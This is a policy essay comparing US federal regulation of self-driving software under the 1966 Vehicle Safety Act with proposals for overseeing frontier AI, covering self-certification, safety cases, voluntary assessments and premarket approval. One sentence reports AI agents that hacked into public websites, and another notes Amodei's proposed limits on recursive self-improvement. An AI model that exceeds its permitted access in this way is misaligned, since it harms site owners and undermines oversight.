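# Lessons from US Federal Oversight of Automated Driving for Governing General AI

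## How the US regulates car safety and what it has tried for self-driving software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, writes safety standards for new motor vehicles, investigates defects and orders recalls. It works under a law from 1966, when every vehicle on the road had a human driver. Since about 2016 it has also had to deal with vehicles that drive themselves, which means judging whether software can drive competently, a question outside its usual work. It has no power to approve vehicles before sale, so it has had to look for other ways to answer that question. Governments that want to oversee general AI systems (models, or products built on them, that can do many kinds of task) now face a similar question. NHTSA has worked on its version for ten years, with some false starts.

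An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the term ADS applies from Level 3 up. At Levels 0 to 2, a human is still the driver. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith classified Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" as Level 2 in his late 2024 primer, *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands*, and noted that Tesla told drivers to pay extra attention while using it.

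Almost every ADS works only under certain conditions. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions its developer built it for, such as particular roads or districts, speeds, weather, and hours of the day. A robotaxi built for dry city streets below 40 miles per hour may drive very well there but fail in a snowstorm. Any fair test has to fit the domain, which is difficult for a regulator because two systems' domains may barely overlap, and a software update can change either one years after the car left the factory. This problem recurs throughout NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a consultation paper on how the agency might judge driving software.

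### The Vehicle Safety Act

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Vehicle Safety Act) governs car safety in the US. Under it, NHTSA writes standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if a problem emerges.

A Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) sets a minimum level for some aspect of a vehicle's or part's performance. NHTSA usually starts from crash data, which it uses to identify a safety problem and estimate its size. It then researches remedies, decides how to measure whether a remedy works, and sets the lowest acceptable result. By law, a standard must meet a need for motor vehicle safety, be technologically and economically practicable, and be stated in objective terms. Objective means that the same test under the same conditions must give the same result, and that compliance must depend on measurement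 rather than opinion. A rule that a car must "drive carefully" would fail this requirement, while one that it must stop within a set number of feet from a given speed, on a surface of known grip, could meet it.

NHTSA has mostly mandated technologies after they have matured, which takes time. The agency's own example is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Engineers began developing it for passenger cars in the late 1980s, and by 1995 three manufacturers had put it in some of their vehicles. By the time NHTSA proposed a standard, 29 percent of model-year 2006 vehicles had the system, and the agency had data from real crashes showing that it worked.

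Under self-certification, the manufacturer, not the government, declares that a vehicle meets federal safety standards. It may use any reasonable means to determine this, and no federal official has to inspect the vehicle before it goes on sale. NHTSA can then check vehicles using its own test procedures. A manufacturer whose vehicles do not meet the standards must remedy them and may have to pay a civil penalty.

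The main alternative to self-certification is premarket approval, which requires a government body to review and accept a product before anyone may sell it. New medicines in the United States need this approval, as do new car models in Europe, where a national authority decides. Under premarket approval, the regulator needs enough expertise to judge the product, and the maker has to wait for a decision. Self-certification gets products to buyers sooner but leaves the regulator to catch mistakes after the products are already in use.

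Under the Act, a maker must recall a vehicle with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the vehicle complies with every standard. NHTSA can investigate, and it can pursue a recall if the maker does not act. This power covers software, and NHTSA has repeatedly treated faulty code as a safety defect. By late 2024 the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise had both carried out recalls. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes the federal recall authority as limited and reactive. The agency does need evidence of a risk, and most of that evidence comes from vehicles in use, so "reactive" is fair. "Limited" is more debatable, because the power covers unreasonable risks from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, including risks that nobody foresaw when writing the standards.

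NHTSA can also exempt vehicles from a standard. The ordinary exemption for vehicles on sale covers at most 2,500 new vehicles per manufacturer per year.

### Why driving software falls between federal and state rules

The federal standards cover things such as brakes, lights, tires, windshield wipers and the protection of occupants in a crash, but not the driver's competence. This was reasonable in 1966, because drivers were people, and the states already licensed them, wrote the rules of the road and punished those who broke them. An ADS falls on both sides of that division because it is both the driver and equipment that a manufacturer puts in a vehicle.

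As Smith explains, the federal standards do not set requirements for how an ADS must perform, although they cover parts that an ADS uses. Suppose a maker installs an ADS in an ordinary model with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. The model already meets every federal standard, so the maker can certify it as before and sell it. States require new human drivers to pass a driving test, but no federal standard tests whether the software can recognize a red light or stop for a school bus.

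Each state can decide whether to set conditions for self-driving software, because federal law overrides a state's vehicle standards only where a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance. California, for example, requires permits, and D'Agostino and colleagues consider its procedures for assessing ADS safety somewhat more robust than the federal ones.

The standards are, however, a serious obstacle to vehicles with no place for a human driver. NHTSA wrote many of its rules for cars with someone behind the wheel, so they require mirrors, a display of the selected gear, and a clear windshield. A company with mediocre software in a conventional car can therefore meet the federal standards more easily than a company with excellent software in a car without mirrors. In late 2024, Smith expected Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, to avoid the problem by adding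 mirrors to its next generation of vehicles.

None of this makes automated driving illegal or unregulated, and Smith warns against both conclusions. NHTSA could write a standard for driving software without a new act of Congress, but it is difficult to find a test of driving competence that meets the Act's three conditions. Good judgment at a busy junction is much harder to measure consistently than stopping distance.

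### Federal attempts from 2016 to 2025

The Department of Transportation has issued policy statements on automated vehicles since 2016. That year, NHTSA promised to rule on simple exemption requests within six months, but the promise proved hard to keep once manufacturers submitted complicated ones.

*Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, a guidance document from 2017, listed 12 safety elements for developers to consider. NHTSA encouraged each company to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment on its website explaining how it dealt with those elements. By June 2020, 23 developers and automakers had done so. NHTSA considered that a significant portion of the industry, though around that time 66 companies held permits to test automated vehicles in California alone.

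The agency's first attempt to look past the vehicle and at the driving came in December 2020, with the *Framework* paper. In legal form this was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, the stage at which an agency asks for comments before it has a rule to propose. It divided the work of an ADS into four functions:

- **Sensing** is the intake of information about the surroundings, through cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), satellite positioning and the like.
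- **Perception** is the interpretation of that information. The system works out where it is and which of the things around it are pedestrians, lane markings or parked trucks.
- **Planning** covers the prediction of what other road users will do and the choice of a path that avoids them, follows the rules of the road and still gets to the destination.
- **Control** is the execution of the plan by steering, accelerating and braking.

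An error in an early function can carry through to the later ones. If the perception software misclassifies a waiting cyclist as a signpost, the planning software will predict that the object stays where it is, and accurate steering will then take the car into the cyclist's path. NHTSA added that performing all four functions well would not be enough for safety. An ADS also has to detect its own malfunctions, respond properly to police and fire crews, withstand hacking and cope with software updates.

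The 2020 notice described two ways a regulator could check all this. Engineering measures test the finished vehicle using a metric and a threshold. Process measures concern how a company looks for hazards during design, ranks them by severity and frequency, and reduces them. NHTSA considered process measures because a single test of a finished car can reveal little about how it will behave in rare situations or after years of use. Industry had already written standards of this type. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers failures that occur without a fault, because the sensors or algorithms cannot handle the conditions or because someone misuses the equipment. UL 4600, published in 2020, was written mainly for automated driving.

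UL 4600 relies on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer begins with a claim, for instance that its robotaxi will yield to pedestrians at every crossing in its domain. It then explains why the claim holds and supplies evidence such as track tests, simulations and design records. D'Agostino and colleagues describe how the developer divides the main claim into smaller ones until it has dealt with every known hazard and stated openly what it does not know. Independent bodies evaluate such documents in the nuclear and maritime industries. A safety case gives the developer much more say over what to show and how than a performance test, in which the regulator decides in advance what the product must do and what counts as a pass.

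NHTSA listed legal tools of increasing force. It could issue more guidance, add a rating of driving competence to the New Car Assessment Program (which gives car buyers comparative safety information), require companies to disclose some or all of a safety case, or write a binding standard. It also sketched possible standards. One was an obstacle course with dummy vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, which the agency thought could provide only a baseline, because no course could come near the variety of real roads. Another would require the software to follow a defensive driving model, so that it seldom got into dangerous positions.

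For the time being, though, the agency held that a binding standard would be premature. No mature ADS was on the market for it to buy and test, and no meaningful data existed on how such systems performed on the road. A standard built on the wrong metric could divert engineering effort from what mattered and give the public false confidence. NHTSA also thought that the Act might forbid a purely precautionary standard. It had already had trouble with an earlier standard, which required trucks and buses with air brakes to stop in much shorter distances without wheel lock-up and in effect forced makers to install antilock devices on each axle. The devices proved unreliable, some trucks lost the use of their brakes entirely, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit struck down the requirements as neither reasonable nor practicable at the time they took effect.

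The brake case is a good reason for caution with an immature technology. The complaint about missing vehicles and data largely reflected conditions in 2020 and is weaker now that companies have put commercial fleets on the road. The Biden administration did not take the notice forward.

NHTSA instead began collecting crash data. Its Standing General Order of 2021 requires about 100 companies to report certain crashes that involve an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver assistance system. Before the order, the agency had no regular source of data on such crashes and relied on news stories, police referrals and whatever companies volunteered, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

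NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), or AV STEP, proposed bringing back voluntary evaluation through a more formal program to assess and oversee vehicles with an ADS. NHTSA published the proposal on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of president, and it never became a rule.

On April 24, 2025, the new administration announced its AV Framework, which has three principles: the safety of automated vehicles already on public roads, the removal of unnecessary regulatory barriers, and commercial deployment. That day NHTSA also cut back some of the crash reporting requirements. It opened an exemption for research and demonstrations to vehicles built in the United States. Previously, only imported vehicles were eligible.

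### The actions of 2026

Much of NHTSA's rule-writing in 2026 has concerned hardware. In March it proposed that vehicles with an ADS and no manual controls should no longer need a gear display, or the wipers and defrosters that keep a windshield clear for a driver. In April it addressed the requirement that makers put a tire information placard on the "driver's side", which these vehicles may not have. A proposal on brakes followed in June. This work updates old rules and does not address how well an ADS drives.

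On March 10, however, NHTSA announced that it had begun work on performance requirements for the ADS itself, which it expects to lead to one or more federal safety standards. It had called this step premature in 2020. The work is still at an early stage. In September, Kara Fischer (2026) reported in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, that the agency was preparing an advance notice on the subject, the same kind of preliminary document it had issued six years before.

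On June 24 the United States joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for a United Nations technical regulation on automated driving. The draft on which NHTSA had sought comments included a safety management system, a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment. The regulation does not bind makers in the United States unless NHTSA writes it into domestic rules. NHTSA withdrew AV STEP on June 25, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable. In its notice, NHTSA cited its own reevaluation, the public comments and its progress on other ADS work.

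On July 30, Zoox received the first exemption for commercial use of a purpose-built robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to develop performance standards for automated vehicles was announced the same day. NHTSA is also preparing a successor to its 2017 guidance. Fischer expects the new version to cover remote operation, software updates and dealings with emergency crews. It will be voluntary, like the 2017 version.

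The Department of Transportation then published a national strategy for automated vehicles on September 3. It replaces the department's earlier policy statements, creates no binding duties and does not change how the federal government and the states divide the work. Smith wrote in late 2024 that Congress had never passed legislation specific to automated driving, apart from minor funding provisions. A 2026 bill for a federal framework, the SELF DRIVE Act, did not make it into the House's main transportation package, and the Eno Center for Transportation thought Congress was unlikely to pass a law on passenger vehicles in the current session. The 1966 Act is still the basis for everything NHTSA does with driving software.

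### The same choices in general AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. As of December 2026, the United States has no general requirement that they obtain government approval before releasing a model. A carmaker with a new ADS is in much the same position, and a government that wants to oversee frontier developers faces four choices that NHTSA has already faced. First, it can leave evaluation voluntary or make it mandatory. Second, it can judge a system by tests with a fixed pass mark or by the developer's own safety case. Third, it can hold every company to the same rules or grant exemptions in exchange for data and closer supervision. Fourth, it can require evidence of safety before release or rely on incident reports, investigations and recalls afterward.

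## Three views on when a developer must show that a system is safe

People disagree most sharply, about both cars and general AI, over when a developer must show that a system is safe. Some would let developers release a system and judge it by what happens in use. Others want developers to prove to an outside body that a system is safe before they release it. Still others would have developers assess their own systems and disclose what they find, with the government stepping in when something goes wrong. Hardly anyone holds one of these views without qualification, and several of the best-known advocates borrow from a rival view.

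### Release first and judge by results

In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, the policy analysts Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer begin their case for putting driverless cars on the road early with the more than 278,000 people who died on US roads from 2018 to 2024. In 2017 Congress considered the AV START Act and an earlier SELF DRIVE Act. Either would have created a federal framework for evaluating automated vehicles, overridden some state rules and given makers a way to sell nationwide. Both bills failed. Unions, trial lawyers and insurers opposed them, and safety groups warned that the public would serve as crash test dummies. Frazier and Thierer reject these objections outright and point out that states would have continued to regulate road safety much as before.

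They write of an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because of excessive caution about new technology. If a robotaxi kills a pedestrian, the victim is identified, and an investigation and a lawsuit probably follow. If a drunk driver kills a pedestrian whom a robotaxi would have avoided, nobody blames the official who kept the robotaxi off the street for that death. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore lean toward delay, even when delay kills more people.

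The number of deaths due to the delay depends on how many miles automated vehicles would have driven without it, and on how many fewer deaths they would have caused per mile than human drivers. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. If automated vehicles had half the death rate of human drivers, they would save about 200 lives a year by doing 1 percent of the driving, and about 10,000 by doing half of it. Frazier and Thierer estimate neither quantity, and they concede that the 2017 bills would not have prevented every later death.

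The fleets were tiny for most of that period. James Owens, a former acting head of NHTSA, wrote in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that one developer had driven about 70 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, and at the national average death rate, human drivers would cause about one death in 70 million miles. Federal law also did not stop companies from putting driving software in conventional cars. Much of the wait was probably due to unfinished software, which a new law would not have changed.

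That arithmetic leaves out what developers learn from cars in use, though. They use data from those cars to improve the software, so a year lost at the start postpones every later improvement. Frazier and Thierer take this point from J. Storrs Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, which blames overregulation and lawsuits for cutting short the learning curve in nuclear power and advanced aviation. They also worry about China, where they expect driverless cars to make up more than 20 percent of sales by 2030.

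In *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Loyola (2025) defends what he calls permissionless innovation, in which a company may try something new without first asking the government. He attributes 94 percent of crashes to human error and expects road deaths to fall to a tiny fraction of today's number once automated vehicles are common enough. Much of the industry makes the same argument. But Loyola thinks full automation may be decades away, so most of that reduction in deaths would come fairly far in the future.

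People who want more regulation can accept part of this argument. In the law review note *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) calls for much more active federal rules but says that standards can lead to deaths by being too strict as well as too lax. If they are too lax, software may stop improving while it still causes avoidable deaths. If they are too strict, human drivers keep causing deaths that the software would have prevented. Fodouop thinks the second error could prove more harmful.

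General AI has no exact equivalent of annual road deaths to weigh against the risks of release, but the closest is deaths from disease. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI development to slow down, but he also emphasizes its potential to cure disease. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay could lead to far more deaths than occur on US roads each year. But his prediction is much less certain than a count of road deaths, and delaying the most capable models might not delay medical uses of existing ones by as much.

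Frazier and Thierer count over 1,500 pending proposals for AI legislation across the country, many of them on conduct that is already illegal, and complain that the sponsors assume the status quo is worth keeping. They want Congress to stop the states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and still an adviser to him, is the most prominent opponent of new federal duties. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he left safety to the developers and said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks favors product liability over an approval regime as the way to discipline AI companies. Under product liability, someone injured by a defective product can sue the maker. The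 maker then has a financial reason to find defects early, and no official has to predict how the product will fail.

Automated driving gives some reason to doubt that lawsuits will quickly establish how safe a system must be. Fodouop found that, as of 2023, the handful of cases over automated driving crashes had settled, had ended on technical grounds or were still pending. Settlements compensate victims, but they do not set a safety standard for the next developer.

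Sacks also distrusts companies that ask for regulation. When Amodei published a plan for federal AI legislation at the end of November 2026, Sacks called it "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor, so it may profit from a rule that burdens both.

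He objects specifically to an earlier draft bill, which he says Anthropic wrote. The draft applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic used in training. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of his October post, where he says some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicts that the bill will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That is a plausible complaint about a fixed threshold, since computing gets cheaper and ordinary companies train larger models each year. Congress could address this by raising the threshold over time while keeping the duties.

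### Require proof before release

Missy Cummings, an expert on automation, drew very different lessons from driverless cars. She joined NHTSA as senior safety adviser in late 2021 and described what she learned there in a 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She begins with the 94 percent figure that Loyola and others rely on. NHTSA's own report described the driver's error as the last event in the chain leading to a crash and cautioned against treating it as the cause. Poor lighting or bad road design may have come earlier in the chain. Cummings argues that automation moves human error to the start of the chain, into the code, where it can go unnoticed until a particular situation exposes it.

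Cummings's main worry is that nobody can list these errors in advance. One example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason and the vehicle behind may hit it. Experts had not anticipated it, and by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. Cummings also describes a Cruise robotaxi that began a left turn in June 2022, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The oncoming car hit it, and people in both vehicles were hurt. A human driver might have misjudged the gap, but would probably have finished the turn.

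Software that works well in one place can also fail in another. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the lidar data that showed the true position. A regulator who had approved the software on a route with ordinary buses would have learned little about this danger. Cummings concludes that developers must keep such models up to date throughout their use, which means a single inspection before release would not be enough.

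Other failures involve whole fleets. About 20 Cruise cars once lost contact with their remote operations center and blocked the road. Stopping when in doubt is sensible for one car, but when many cars do it at once, they can keep an ambulance from reaching a hospital.

Cummings concludes from this that companies should not police themselves. She wants agencies to define reasonable operating boundaries for systems that use AI, issue permits based on those boundaries, and set their own limits where there is a clear danger. This is somewhat less strict than requiring proof that an entire system is safe, since a permit could cover only a few streets in good weather. She also calls it irresponsible to demand a ban on AI or even a pause.

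Her examples show that driving software fails in strange ways, but they are little evidence of whether it fails more often than people do. Her one comparison is that self-driving cars appeared to have about twice the rate of rear-end collisions. Three years later, Frazier and Thierer wrote that automated vehicles are far safer than human drivers. Her treatment of general AI is also dated. She wrote that a language model might give you nonsense while a self-driving car could kill you. By September 2026, two US senators were citing AI agents that had hacked into public websites.

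According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles*, legal scholar Amin Yacoub proposes a more complete form of approval, in which Congress would let NHTSA review every new vehicle technology before the public can buy it. A maker would submit its driving system to the agency and could not install it in cars for sale until the agency approved it. Yacoub compares this with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines before sale, and with the Federal Communications Commission, which Congress created to oversee new broadcasting technology.

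Yacoub also argues that premarket approval need not always mean waiting for the full procedure, since the FDA can authorize a product quickly in an emergency, as it did with a COVID-19 vaccine. He adds that an early review might spare manufacturers the loss of sales and customer loyalty that recalls cause. He considers the unknown risks of driving systems a reason for more oversight, even if these systems are less obviously dangerous than a bad drug.

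The FDA comparison has a weak point, however. A drug company can test a fixed compound by comparing a defined group of patients who take it with others who don't, but driving software changes with each update, and its results depend on where it drives. The Regulatory Review introduces his proposal with NHTSA figures that include nearly 400 crashes in about ten months, six of them fatal. These figures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they concern cars with autopilot features, in which a human was still supposed to be driving.

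Some within the federal government also wanted earlier action. In February 2021 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not write vehicle standards, publicly criticized NHTSA in a letter for being willing to let manufacturers define safety, and urged it to lead with specific standards. Fodouop, who recounts the dispute, warns that NHTSA could become a "tombstone agency", a nickname critics gave the Federal Aviation Administration for acting only after people had died.

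Amodei carries the demand for early evidence further than Cummings or Yacoub does, because he would apply it while a model is still in development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five elements of a federal law:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the dangers of their models.
- **Testing and auditing.** Outside bodies would check the models and the developers' claims about them.
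- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
- **Speed limits.** These would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Developers would slow the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up.

According to VandeHei and Allen, the plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, and a government power to block training or releases. Car regulation has no equivalent to the power over training. A prototype car in a garage endangers nobody on the road, but before a company sells a new AI model, it can use the model to write code and do research, including research on the model's successor. A check at the point of sale could therefore come too late.

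Amodei's view rests on the claim that people can change the size of the risk. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Competition gives companies a reason to skimp on this work, but a legal duty would bind them all, so none would fall behind by being careful.

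He still thinks that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He therefore accepts much of the argument about the harm done by delay.

An earlier Anthropic proposal suggests that the government might rarely use a blocking power. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, Politico obtained a confidential draft in October 2026 that would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would have left smaller harms to other rules. By contrast, a car defect that threatens one death at a time can lead to a recall.

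Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits at the same time as Amodei. VandeHei and Allen take this as an admission that the companies do not trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may also want to keep new competitors out. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post at the conservative magazine National Review, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

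Some critics want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he observes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Like Sacks's charge of capture, this is an objection to letting Amodei design the rules, and it would be weaker against rules that Congress wrote and an independent agency enforced. A company's self-interest is a good reason to read its draft closely, but it does not settle whether requiring evidence of safety before release would prevent harm.

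A bill before Congress, S. 2938, would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Its sponsors are Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced system without taking part in the program. Taking part is a weaker condition than passing a test, so the bill would guarantee an examination without setting the standard a system has to meet. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which the senators wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

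The bill has not become law. In mid-September 2026 its sponsors were still pressing Senate leaders for a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported on November 30 that AI legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce theirs.

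Other senators have been working on a mixture of approval and liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports from the same talks that federal courts would also have a role. A judge might then have to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, perhaps before it had hurt anyone.

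### Self-assessment and disclosure, with enforcement afterward

Defenders of the 1966 car safety law think it already combines freedom to innovate with protection for the public. Owens, now chief legal and policy officer at the driverless vehicle company Nuro, wrote his 2025 brief in a personal capacity. He contrasts self-certification with type approval, the premarket approval that most other countries require for new car technology, sometimes before testing. Under type approval, if no standard for the technology exists, the maker has to wait until officials write one or set up a pilot program. Owens thinks early driverless car development was concentrated in the United States because makers there didn't need this approval.

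The most useful part of Owens's argument is his account of how standards and recalls fit together. Federal standards have only ever covered common situations on the road, and NHTSA deals with rare ones through investigations and recalls. The standard for light-vehicle brakes, for example, contains more than 20 test procedures, but they don't include every way a driver might need to brake. Owens would treat driving software in the same way.

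He does eventually want binding tests before sale, which he likens to a driver's license. A human applicant is tested on a modest set of ordinary situations, not on every conceivable emergency. Under his plan, NHTSA would begin with empty test roads, where a vehicle would have to keep its lane, obey signs and handle faded paint or construction cones. It would then add other road users. Each maker would certify its vehicles for particular operational design domains, so a car built only for highways would not have to pass tests in a school zone.

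A developer might tune its software to pass the test without improving its driving, much as some diesel cars once detected emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. To prevent this, Owens proposes writing each test as a range of conditions and letting NHTSA choose among them. For example, the developer would know that its car would face an intersection, but not how many roads would meet there or where the other vehicles would be.

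Owens expects the whole process to take about a decade. He argues that the benefits would arrive sooner because makers follow NHTSA's drafts and design for the expected rule. Most new vehicles already complied with the standards for electronic stability control and rearview displays when NHTSA completed them. In the meantime, he would have developers share factual data about unusual situations through a common library. If one company's cars encountered an odd piece of road equipment, the others could prepare for it without encountering it themselves.

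Much of this depends on the developers' good faith. Owens calls them mostly ethical and safety-sensitive, and argues that they have a commercial reason to be careful because one company's accident can damage the reputation of all. But sharing the damage can also tempt a weak company to take chances, since it bears only part of the harm. Owens defends self-certification, but he also speaks well of California's permits, which require developers to submit evidence of safety before they move from testing with a human driver to driverless testing and then to commercial service.

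GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) gives a stronger reason for overseeing new technology only after it goes on sale. NHTSA first asked for comments on electric vehicle safety in 1991, proposed a standard in 1998 and issued it in 2010. The standard required batteries not to break loose, leak or shock rescuers in a crash, and NHTSA was still working on battery fires years later. If makers had needed a finished standard before selling electric cars, buyers would have waited nearly two decades.

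The commentary also compares two more recent inventions. Cameras and screens that replace side mirrors have been on sale in Europe since 2016 but had not reached the United States by 2022, because an existing US standard covers mirrors. Blind-spot alerts did not replace anything a standard required, and makers quickly put them in many new cars. NHTSA can act on a dangerous flaw before it has injured anybody. But the agency has to learn about the flaw, and with complicated software the maker will usually know first.

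Supporters of transparency laws want to bring a similar arrangement to general AI. California's SB 53 is the main American example, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a federal version. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to take steps against catastrophic risks and disclose them, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

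Officials can write a disclosure law without knowing what a safe model looks like, which helps while experts still disagree about it. The developer must put its commitments in writing, and researchers, customers and the press can then compare them with what it does. If it breaks a commitment, a regulator has something specific to enforce. Amodei also describes what he calls a race to the top. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company, but the mechanism is believable, and it works only if outsiders can see what each company does.

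Critics reply that a company can disclose a danger and release the model anyway. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the House draft did too little about advanced AI, and the draft would also have taken away the states' power to do more.

AI's rapid progress makes the choice harder. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts slow political institutions with AI that could hardly program four years earlier and now produces most of the leading AI companies' code. A standard that took as long as the one for electric vehicles would be useless by the time it appeared, which favors disclosure and later enforcement. But investigations also take time, and a model that causes harm may have a more capable successor before anyone establishes what went wrong.

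Fodouop proposes a way to shorten this delay for cars. After each crash, NHTSA would reconstruct what happened from the vehicle's sensor data, use simulation to find out what better software would have done, and revise its standards to match. An automated car can record a terabyte of data in less than an hour, but when NHTSA began collecting crash reports in 2021, it asked companies to fill in a PDF form with a box for a written narrative. The agency would still learn from accidents under this proposal, but it would turn each lesson into a binding requirement for every developer much sooner.

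### The factual questions in dispute

These positions rest partly on values, such as how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. They also rest on different answers to questions of fact:

- How much harm does a delay cause, and would a requirement to prove safety first really be what causes the delay?
- Can any examination before release predict how a system will behave once large numbers of people use it?
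- Do developers assess their own systems accurately and report what they find when nobody outside can check?
- Do dangerous faults show themselves early enough, and on a small enough scale, for recalls, lawsuits or investigations to prevent most of the harm?
- Can a government find enough experts to judge these systems, and can they decide as quickly as the systems change?
- Would a duty to prove safety keep out capable new competitors, or mainly those who had not done the work?

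## Whether voluntary evaluation works

A government that has no power to approve a product before sale can still ask the manufacturer for evidence that it is safe. Asking is quick and needs no new law. But any company can decline, and those with the weakest evidence have the most reason to. NHTSA has asked developers of driving software for such evidence since 2017, requesting very little at first and much more later.

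### The self-assessments and the Tempe crash

The 2017 Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment was undemanding. Companies could write what they liked about NHTSA's 12 safety elements, such as how the car detects and reacts to objects and what it does when something fails. NHTSA set no minimum for the evidence, did not review or approve the assessments, and told companies they did not have to delay testing while they wrote one. Even so, many developers did not publish an assessment.

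At a public meeting in November 2019, an investigator from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said that some of the documents contained a good amount of detail and others read like marketing brochures. More than five years later, NHTSA complained that the public had little information on basic matters such as how many automated vehicles were on the roads and where they drove. The information people could find had often come through the companies promoting the technology.

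The NTSB held that meeting to conclude its investigation of a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. The human operator, whose job was to take over in such a case, was looking at a phone.

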